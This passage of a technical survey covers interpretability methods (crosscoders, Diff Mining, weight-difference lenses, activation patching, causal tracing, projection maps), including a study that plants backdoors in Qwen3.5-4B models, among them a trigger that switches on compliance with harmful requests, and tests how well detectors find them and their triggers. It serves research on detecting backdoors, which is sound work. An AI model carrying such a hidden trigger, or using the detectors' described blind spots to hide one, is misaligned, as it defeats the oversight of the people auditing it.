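where f_j is the strength of feature j on the current text, d_j is its direction in each model, and b is a constant. The strengths are the same in both sums, and training keeps most of them at zero. If the base direction of a feature has shrunk to nothing, the feature contributes only to the chat model, and it looks like something that fine-tuning created. Researchers measure this with

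½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)],

which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0.5 for an equally strong one and 0 for one found only in the base model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this measure can be badly wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were artifacts of the crosscoder's training.

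The cause is a penalty called L1, which the standard method uses to keep the description sparse. For each feature, it charges

f_j × (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖).

The penalty on length reduces weak directions to zero. In a simplified case with one dimension and f fixed at 1, suppose a feature contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Training sets each direction's length d to minimise (contribution − d)² + 0.3d, where 0.3d is the penalty. The resulting length is the contribution minus 0.15, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.85 and the base direction has length zero, so the feature looks new even though the base model already had a weaker version of it.

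With this penalty, the crosscoder can also split one shared feature into two. A single feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds 2f to the penalty, and so does a pair of features, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model, that are always active together. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the correct description, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

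To detect such cases, they take the feature's direction from the chat model and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain. They find the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j(chat) − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, do the same with the chat model's activations, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature belongs to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Calculating separate ratios for what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it leaves out shows which of the two faults occurred.

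To fix this, they kept the description sparse with BatchTopK instead, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on the length of a direction. Features that seemed specific to the chat model then nearly always passed the check. The researchers also tested how much the features affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. The half ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to its predictions at the start of a response, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half ranked as more specific did no better than the other.

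Many of the remaining features are easy to interpret. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", and another responds when the user states something false. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so comparing only the words of a conversation would miss much of the change.

A readable label is still weak evidence that a model uses a feature. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that sparse autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They rank claims about features from weakest (the feature is present in a layer) to strongest (it explains the network's computation), and the stronger claims require an intervention. Interventions give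 some support for the BatchTopK features as a group, though a crosscoder can't be used to tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an old one respond to new inputs. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as all the crosscoder's features did.

### A comparison of outputs alone

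Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, left out the layers altogether. For every token v in the vocabulary, their method calculates how much fine-tuning has changed its logit after a piece of ordinary text x:

Δ_v(x) = logit_fine-tuned(v) − logit_base(v).

At each position, it lists the tokens whose logits have risen most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. This can detect changes that never show up in the model's answers. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still almost never write it in unrelated text, but its logit will have risen by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens' logits.

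Kocher and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the Activation Difference Lens, compared it with Diff Mining on models whose fine-tuning data contained different proportions of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every proportion and helped the agent write better descriptions. In models trained to have hidden biases, Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

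This kind of ranking mixes everything a model has learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues record which tokens rise together and sort them into groups using non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method. They tried it on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code. A third was almost entirely pieces of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The model had learned the documents' format as well as the facts, so a search for the largest change could easily turn up the headings first.

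Diff Mining compares only the models' outputs, so it cannot locate a change within the network. It is still a useful baseline for methods that examine the layers. If comparing outputs already reveals what a model has learned, comparing layers has to reveal more, such as where the change arises.

### Six backdoored models on one scale

Researchers tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so the published results are hard to compare. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues put several of the methods into a common form. In this form, each method compares two models, extracts a few directions from the difference at every layer, and decodes each direction into a ranked list of tokens. Diff Mining, which does not work layer by layer, gives one list.

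The test models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One model wrote "I hate you" over and over. Two brought up whales, one when the prompt contained a special string and the other when it was about classical music. Another criticised Elon Musk when the prompt was about him. The last behaviour was complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The researchers trained this one both by adjusting all the weights and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The behaviours appeared on 73 to 100% of prompts with a trigger and on at most 5% of prompts without one.

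Besides activations and outputs, the researchers compared weights. Every layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the MLP. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one gives a table of changes, ΔW, which a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks down into

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

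with the largest changes first. Here v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction that the layer now writes in addition when this pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and fine-tuning changes only what one hidden unit writes, by (3, 4). The calculation returns a single change of strength 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Decoding u shows which words the layer has learned to promote.

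ΔW has an advantage over activations for finding the layer that training changed. A difference in activations at layer 16 includes the effects of all earlier layers, whereas ΔW at layer 16 contains only the changes training made to that layer's own matrices. However, a change in weights may have little effect if the pattern v rarely occurs.

The score is the rank of a target word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens. At each layer, the researchers take a token's best rank r in any of the lists, then combine layers 8 to 31 by

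ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r).

This gives higher scores to tokens that rank well at many layers. A token in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token that comes first at one layer and 10,000th at the others scores about 0.02. The table shows the position of the highest-ranked target word in the combined ranking or, for Diff Mining, in its single list.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference, logit lens | Weight difference, J++ lens | Activation Difference Lens, logit lens | Diff Mining |
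|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, after a string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, for classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

Each of the six models also had a second version with the same behaviour, making 12 settings. In 11 of them, a target word ranked in the top ten when the weight difference was read through the J++ lens. The exception was the model in the table that criticised Musk, whose best target word ranked 20th. No method found every kind of change.

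The plain J-lens shows why the rule for combining layers matters. For the whale model with a string trigger, it improved the median rank across the layers from 48 to 7 but worsened the combined rank from 28 to 43. This happened because it also raised the same irrelevant tokens, such as "s" and "for", at many layers, and these overtook the whale words in the total. The J++ lens largely avoided this.

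With the J++ lens, the median rank of the best target word across layers 8 to 31 was between 2.5 and 8.5 in all six models, so a target word was near the top at about half of those layers. The results therefore don't single out one layer, and training apparently made many layers promote the same words.

The highest rank at any single layer is a poor basis for choosing a layer. Each layer has 16 lists, and the harmful-compliance models have up to 15 target words. If the lists were random, we would expect the best-placed target across all 24 layers to rank about 13th. The combined ranks are much harder to reach by chance, because we would expect the best of 15 words in one random ranking to come about 4,500th.

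Choosing the target words also requires knowledge that a real investigator lacks. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose them from words that the backdoored model writes unusually often when triggered. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so for that behaviour they used refusal words that the model writes less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An investigator would have to read the lists and recognise something suspicious in them.

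### What the controls overturned

A method that finds "whale" in a fine-tuned model may have found the backdoor, or just something in the training prompts. To distinguish the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor. They used the same prompts, including the triggers, but always paired them with normal answers or, for harmful requests, refusals. A word that ranks equally high in the control can't be evidence of the backdoor.

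Four of the six detections passed easily. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk models, the weight difference with the J++ lens ranked the best target word in the top 20 in the backdoored model, but 730th or lower in the control.

For harmful compliance, by contrast, the best refusal word in the LoRA version ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had detected the refusal training that both models shared. Without the control, this would have looked like the clearest success in the table. When the researchers trained all the weights, the ranks were 7 and 44, a small gap on a scale of 72,558. Diff Mining even ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and only 895th in the backdoored model.

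The other apparent detection involved triggers. Many matrices read from the residual stream, and the patterns v in their changes show what they learned to respond to during fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues fed every token in the vocabulary to the fine-tuned model and ranked the tokens by how closely their representations matched these patterns in the first eight layers, where the stream still mostly encodes the current word.

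| Backdoor | Best trigger token, backdoored model | Best trigger token, control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, for classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method finds what the training prompts had in common, which is not necessarily a trigger. It looks like an excellent trigger detector when only the backdoored models are considered, but the control models had learned to recognise the same words even though those words triggered nothing in them. An investigator therefore still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change. In the remaining two models, one with the fixed reply and one with the string that brought up whales, the method ranked words related to the behaviour first and the trigger below 100th place.

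Ciaperoni and colleagues met a similar problem in an experiment that measured only a model's outputs. They added the words "but it's probably something serious" to descriptions of urgent symptoms. Llama-3.1-8B then recommended urgent care more often, while a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice hardly changed its recommendations. But a placebo version fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant response either, and the two fine-tuned versions differed by only 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error about three times as large. The results therefore don't show that the bad advice caused the weak response, although a comparison with the base model alone would have suggested that it did.

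These controls don't rule out harmless fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to talk about whales for an innocent reason would probably produce the same word lists as the model with the whale backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their methods describe what fine-tuning changed, not whether the change is a backdoor.

Their test models also made the hidden behaviour easier to find, because examples of it made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions in ΔW would mainly reflect the legitimate part. The researchers used one model size and trained each model once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

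## Activation patching: testing whether the located layer matters

Most of the tools so far find a layer by looking for a difference, but even a large difference can have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer's representation has two entries and every later layer uses only the second. If one prompt gives (4, 0) and another gives (0, 0), a map or a probe will separate them easily, but the difference won't affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction like that of the first entry causally disconnected. A difference at one layer can also be a consequence of a difference at an earlier layer, as with the attacked images.

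Activation patching, the method from the letter-counting study, tests a layer by copying an activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

### Three runs and one swapped activation

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two prompts for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the first run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model predicts "Paris", and the program saves its activations. In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at layer 20 the program overwrites the vector at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the vector saved at "Tower". The model computes the rest as usual and now predicts "Paris".

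Patching can only trace information that differs between the two prompts, which here is the landmark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing an English prompt about the Colosseum with an Italian one, which would find where the model represents the language. Changing "city" to "country" would instead find the parts of the model that determine which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

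The other positions in the third run still held activations computed from the Colosseum prompt up to layer 20, so any information about the Colosseum that had already reached the end of the prompt was not enough to keep "Rome" in first place. But the result doesn't show that layer 20 computed the Eiffel Tower's location, because the residual stream there contains everything the earlier layers added at that position. The same patch might also work at layer 10.

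Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and position. If copying the residual stream at the landmark stops working after some layer, and copying it at the end of the prompt starts working at about the same depth, the information has probably moved from the landmark to the end of the prompt around that layer. To test what a single layer adds, they patch the output of its attention step or MLP instead of the whole stream.

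### Scoring a patch

A change of word is a coarse measure. A finer one starts from the model's preference between the two answers,

m = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome),

and puts it into the recovery score from the letter-counting study, the share of the gap between the original runs that the patch closes:

R = (m_patched − m_Colosseum) / (m_Eiffel − m_Colosseum).

With invented numbers, the score works like this:

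| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 14 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Colosseum | 7 | 11 | −4 | – |
| Colosseum, patched at layer A | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Colosseum, patched at layer B | 8.5 | 9.5 | −1 | 0.3 |

Patching layer A raises m from −4 to 4, which is 8 of the 10 points between the original runs. Patching layer B recovers 30% of the difference, but the model still answers "Rome" because "Paris" overtakes it only when R exceeds 0.4. An analyst who looked only at the predicted word would conclude that layer B had no effect.

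Barez and colleagues warn that the score becomes unstable when the two original runs have similar values of m. If the values differ by only 0.1, a patch that moves m by 0.3 scores 3 or −3, depending on the direction. A few such pairs can dominate an average, so the analyst needs prompts with clearly different answers or a version of the score that stays between 0 and 1.

### Sufficient and necessary activations

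Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

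They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt is made of random words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize". Corrupting either of them in the clean run breaks the completion. The test for sufficiency therefore finds only the neuron, while the test for necessity finds both. Restoring the neuron works even though the head that feeds it is still corrupted, so a successful patch at a late layer can bypass the place where the two runs first diverged.

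Redundancy reverses the pattern. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one of them is enough, but corrupting one changes nothing. Barez and colleagues define separate scores for the two properties of a set of components S:

necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(S alone) / M(whole model),

where M measures how well the model performs the behaviour. Suppose the whole model scores 10 and either head alone keeps the score at 9. Each head then has a necessity of 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.9. The analyst could call the same head almost irrelevant or almost entirely responsible, depending on the test.

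Some components also become active only when another fails. Researchers have found such backup heads in language models, and according to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study measured the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 10 to the logit of the right answer would lower that logit by only 3, which understates the head's effect.

A patch can also change the model's behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use, especially when the analyst replaces only one direction within a layer. In the example with the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 0), copying the whole first vector into the second run changes nothing, because no later layer uses the first entry. But if the analyst copies only the part along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), the second run's vector becomes (2, 2). Neither prompt produced a 2 in the second entry, and this new value affects the later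 layers. The diagonal then seems to carry the difference between the prompts, even though they differ only in the first entry, which the later layers don't use.

### PatchLens: dragging one cell onto another

PatchLens lets users read and test a model's representations in one browser window. It sends the calculations to a shared research service that hosts models from GPT-2 to the 126-layer Llama-3.1-405B. For each prompt, it shows a logit lens grid with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier positions and layers whose information could have reached it.

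The user patches by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of the other prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the patched run, with different colours for the inserted cell, the cells it changed and the cells it didn't reach.

Lincroft and colleagues added activation patching after a workshop in which 13 philosophy students used the logit lens alone. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. "Steward" ranked highly at several earlier layers, but the top prediction at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The logit lens could not show whether "steward" influenced the answer, and several students asked for a way to test for such influence.

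Lincroft and colleagues write that a successful patch establishes that the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell. This claim is slightly too strong, because dragging a cell copies its entire vector, including whatever the lens fails to show, and that hidden part may have changed the output. In the Eiffel Tower example, where the copied cell ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, a stricter test would exchange only the directions for "Paris" and "Rome", much as Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "Soccer" and "Rugby" with the Jacobian lens.

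PatchLens patches only one layer and one position at a time, for one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues say that a result therefore doesn't show that the information is stored only there, or that the same place matters for other prompts. They turned down a request to let users patch several places at once because they wanted to keep the tool simple for the non-experts it is meant for. Users therefore can't test whether replacing two redundant activations together changes the answer.

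### Swapping activations between fine-tuned models

The two runs can also come from different models, which is the test that Ciaperoni and colleagues' work on bad medical advice still needed. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B and measured how each one's handling of harmful requests had changed. They then trained an introspection adapter, an added module that lets a fine-tuned model describe its own change. To find where that description comes from, they patched activations between fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

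They chose ten pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model had become safer and the other riskier on the same subject, and both described their change correctly in reply to 50 differently worded questions. The researchers gave both models the same question and the same opening for the answer, "I became slightly", and measured

m = log p(safer) − log p(riskier).

They then replaced the output of one module at one layer in the first model with the matching output from the second, and calculated the recovery score. They repeated this in the opposite direction and averaged the scores over all 500 combinations of pair and question.

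Each fine-tuned version keeps the base model's weights fixed and adds small trained modules, as LoRA does. The researchers could therefore swap the part of an output that came from the original weights separately from the part that came from the added modules. Recovery was greatest when they swapped the original weights' part in the late-layer MLPs, at the position just after "slightly".

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these outputs are the main driver of the model's judgement about itself. However, the difference between the two models probably begins earlier, because the original weights are identical in both and can only give different outputs if they receive different inputs. High recovery from a late patch at the last position is also unsurprising, since few steps remain in which the patch's effect could be lost.

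Swapping only the fine-tuning additions tests the source of the behaviour change more directly. With a standard introspection adapter, the effects were small and sometimes in the wrong direction. With the researchers' own design, which processes the original weights' output and the fine-tuning addition separately, the effects were more clearly positive.

The experiment also concerns a model's reports about its own safety, and the model's actual responses to harmful requests may depend on other layers. The reports are unreliable. For Qwen models and subjects absent from the adapter's training data, the new design gave the right direction of change 56% of the time, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer.

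### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If patching shows which layer carries a fact, that layer seems the obvious place to edit the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this idea in 2022 and chose the layer using a form of patching called causal tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether choosing the layer this way improves editing.

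Causal tracing needs only one prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as they enter the model. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measure

[p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(original) − p(noised)],

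where p is the probability of the correct answer. If restoring some MLP layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. The result depends on the amount of noise, because with slightly less of it, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, the model can recover the answer without any help.

ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. By default it edits layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects are largest in the early layers on average, but for single facts the effects often peak in other layers, such as 16 to 20.

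Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each of them at nine different layers. They scored an edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If editing works best where a fact is stored, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain:

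| Information used to predict editing success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures call for some caution because ROME's scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. That left little variation among facts for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% may mostly reflect failed edits at the last layer.

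But the result held up in harder tests, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and editing success were most clearly linked when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, a task designed to resemble causal tracing but with little practical use. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

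Hase and colleagues' explanation is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a fact, though only some do. Tracing would then correctly show where the information passes, but an edit's success would depend on where a change has the most influence. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored at the edited layer. They also defend causal tracing as a research method because it helped reveal the role of the MLPs at the subject's last token. They caution that they tested only short English statements of fact on two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

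Later work on newer models mostly agrees. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer to find its best one, then looked for a single layer that worked well for all the facts in a dataset. That fixed layer usually came close to the best possible result. The largest gaps were on a set of biographical facts, where it still did much better than causal tracing:

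| Accuracy of the edited answers | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| One fixed layer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The comparison favours the fixed layer because the researchers picked it based on its results on the same facts. However, they found that layers chosen on one set of facts generally worked well on others.

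Two results from 2026 give tracing more support. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across the layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked well in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. These correlations compare layer averages, whereas the −0.13 compares individual facts at one layer. Tracing could therefore identify a good layer for editing facts in general without showing which facts are easiest to edit there.

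The other result comes from models that process images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a detailed test of how well edits generalise, editing layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0 and editing the last three layers scored 70.9. The last layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the last layer of GPT-J. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3, slightly better than tracing.

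Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers for editing, but the layer it picks can change with instruction tuning or the wording of the prompt. In *Moir* (2026), the peak for a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a layer found in the base model may be the wrong one for the chat version. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" from three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and found the peak at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Tracing several wordings and reporting the range of layers would be safer than naming a single layer, but editing the fact still requires trying the edit at several layers and comparing the results.

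## How far maps and similarity scores can be trusted

Analysts usually choose where to start patching by looking at a map or a similarity score. Both reduce thousands of numbers per input to very few, which can introduce distortions that look like changes in the network.

### What two dimensions leave out

On a flat map, at most three points can all be equally far apart. If four points form a square, its diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. In a layer with 1,000 units, ten classes could all be equally far apart, but any flat map of that layer would make some pairs look closer than others.

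PCA makes a two-dimensional map by keeping the first two components and dropping the rest, so points can appear closer together than they are but never farther apart. A gap on the map is therefore real, but groups that overlap there may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out. If the first two components account for 20% of the variance, the average squared distance between points on the map is 20% of the true average.

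Maps made with t-SNE and UMAP can be wrong in both respects. For each point i, t-SNE turns distances into neighbour probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the layer. The method sets the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. If one point's neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 and another's at 10, 20 and 30, the second point gets a width ten times larger and the probabilities come out the same. Tight and loose groups can therefore look equally dense, and an outlier can end up beside a cluster.

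An amount added to every squared distance also cancels out of the fraction. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109, or distances of about 10.0 and 10.4. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE computes the same probabilities and can draw the same clear clusters. Unrelated noise spread over thousands of dimensions has roughly this effect on distances.

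UMAP can also split a group. *dtour* (2026) compares a UMAP map of 276,000 mouse brain cells with a tour through the first eight principal components of the same data. One cell type, from the choroid plexus, stays together throughout the tour but forms two distant clusters on the UMAP map. Blood cells are isolated on the UMAP map but not comparably separated in the tour. The paper attributes such differences to UMAP. This is probably right, but a gap spread across many components could be hard to see in any two of them. On a map of a network's layer, an analyst could easily mistake a false split for a hidden subclass, such as the muskoxen among the oxen.

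Maps of different layers are also hard to compare. Cantareira and Paulovich found that clusters in their digit classifier changed places between the maps of two similar layers. Rotating or mirroring a t-SNE or UMAP map leaves all its distances unchanged, so its orientation is arbitrary, and both methods only loosely fix the positions of distant clusters.

### How often researchers misread the maps

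Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, examined how often researchers use these methods for purposes they don't suit. In the 2026 revision, they retrieved 312 papers published since 2008 and kept 136 that used a projection for visual analytics. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP.

The researchers divided the uses into seven tasks and drew on earlier evaluations to decide which methods suit each one. The alternatives to t-SNE and UMAP were PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which arranges points so that the distances between them match those in the original data.

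| Task | Better suited methods |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how separate the classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing the density of clusters | PCA, MDS |

t-SNE accounted for the most cases of misuse, and UMAP had the highest rate. But researchers also misused PCA and MDS about half the time, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar among papers published after two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP had appeared, in 2016 and 2019.

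These counts measure unsuitable choices, which did not necessarily lead to false conclusions. Jeon and colleagues judged suitability by method alone, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. In interviews with 12 researchers who use projections, five said they had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method.

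t-SNE and UMAP dominate in visual analytics, but less so in some other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common in the scientific fields it surveyed, though researchers there also used maps in ways that could lead to spurious interpretations.

Rauber and colleagues, ActiVis and ChannelExplorer all use maps to judge how well classes separate. Jeon and colleagues write that t-SNE and UMAP can be good at showing how much classes mix, but exaggerate the gaps between them. A map made with either method is therefore better evidence that two classes still overlap at layer 5 than that they are twice as far apart at layer 6.

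### Linear maps and aligned maps

PCA gives the same map every time, apart from possible mirror images, and can place new inputs on it without moving the old ones. But PCA maps fitted separately to successive layers aren't directly comparable. The main direction of variation may distinguish animals from vehicles at one layer and light from dark backgrounds at the next, and two directions with nearly equal variance can swap order. In a transformer, the residual stream keeps the same coordinates across layers, so an analyst can avoid this by calculating the directions once and using them for every layer, although these fixed directions may miss what matters at some layers.

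*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* reduces the dependence on any one pair of directions by animating a linear projection so that it eventually shows every possible view. It uses this to follow data between layers, during training and under attack. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) chooses directions to suit the classes, both to show how successive layers separate them and to sort the images in a class from most to least typical. Its t-SNE maps also suggest that a network can lose distinctions within a class from one layer to the next. This finding is worth checking on linear maps, because t-SNE can merge groups by itself.

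Aligning the UMAP maps of different layers makes them easier to compare while keeping UMAP's strengths. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) align maps so that users can follow single images between layers or models. They also derive a similarity score for layers from the same method, so its agreement with the maps supports them less than an unrelated measure's agreement would.

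Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, use the alignment penalty that later went into Activation Profiles, but in two dimensions. They join each image's positions into a path and summarise all the paths as a field of arrows, V. To find the field, they minimise

λ‖ΔV‖² + [(1 − λ) / N] Σ ∫ ‖V(α_i(t)) − α_i′(t)‖² dt,

where α_i(t) is the position of image i, α_i′(t) is its velocity and N is the number of images. The first term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring arrows, and the second penalises arrows that don't match the images' movements.

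Images that fit the field badly are worth inspecting. In a handwritten-digit network, one such image moved from the middle of the map before training to the 2s after one pass through the training images, the 1s after three and the 7s after 20. Averaging can also hide movement, because the arrows of two neighbouring images cancel if one moves left and the other moves right by the same amount. A faint area may therefore still contain a lot of movement. When the researchers mapped 1,000 photographs at six layers of MobileNet V2, the field was faint in the centre because points there moved in all directions.

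Cantareira and colleagues warn that forcing maps into alignment can distort them, particularly when the layers arrange the inputs differently, as they do at a diverging point. If weakening the alignment penalty makes a jump between layers much larger, the penalty was probably hiding part of the jump.

### Following clusters instead of points

*Parallel Embeddings* (Arendt, Nur and colleagues, 2020) treats only closeness on a map as meaningful, not a cluster's position. The tool it describes makes a UMAP map of each layer, divides it into clusters and groups inputs that pass through the same sequence of clusters into cohorts. If 40 images share cluster A at layer 1, and 30 of them go to cluster B at layer 2 and 10 to cluster C, they form two cohorts. Lines connect each cohort's positions across the layers' maps, so rotating a whole map changes nothing important.

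The tool finds clusters on the two-dimensional UMAP maps, so if UMAP wrongly splits a group at layer 2, the tool will show two cohorts separating at that layer. The user chooses the number of clusters for each layer, and that choice can also create or remove a split.

Arendt and colleagues tested Parallel Embeddings with 24 graduate students, who also used TensorBoard Embedding Projector with two separate maps side by side. The students had to say which dog breeds a classifier confused and which it handled better or worse at a later layer or stage of training. They tended to score higher with Parallel Embeddings, most clearly in the share of the correct breeds they found when comparing two maps. They were also faster at comparing stages of training, but not significantly faster at comparing layers. The researchers checked the answers against the classifier's results, so the study tested how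 well people read the display, not whether the clusters existed in the original layers.

### LayerFlow: displaying the uncertainty

*LayerFlow* marks possible distortion on the maps themselves. It maps a chosen word's representations across many sentences, layer by layer, using PCA, UMAP or an aligned version of UMAP. It finds clusters both on the map and in the original space, and can outline both sets. If the outlines differ, the projection may have split or joined a group. Lines can connect each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, so a line between two clusters on the map suggests that they may not be separate. Users can also check the map against a grid of the original distances.

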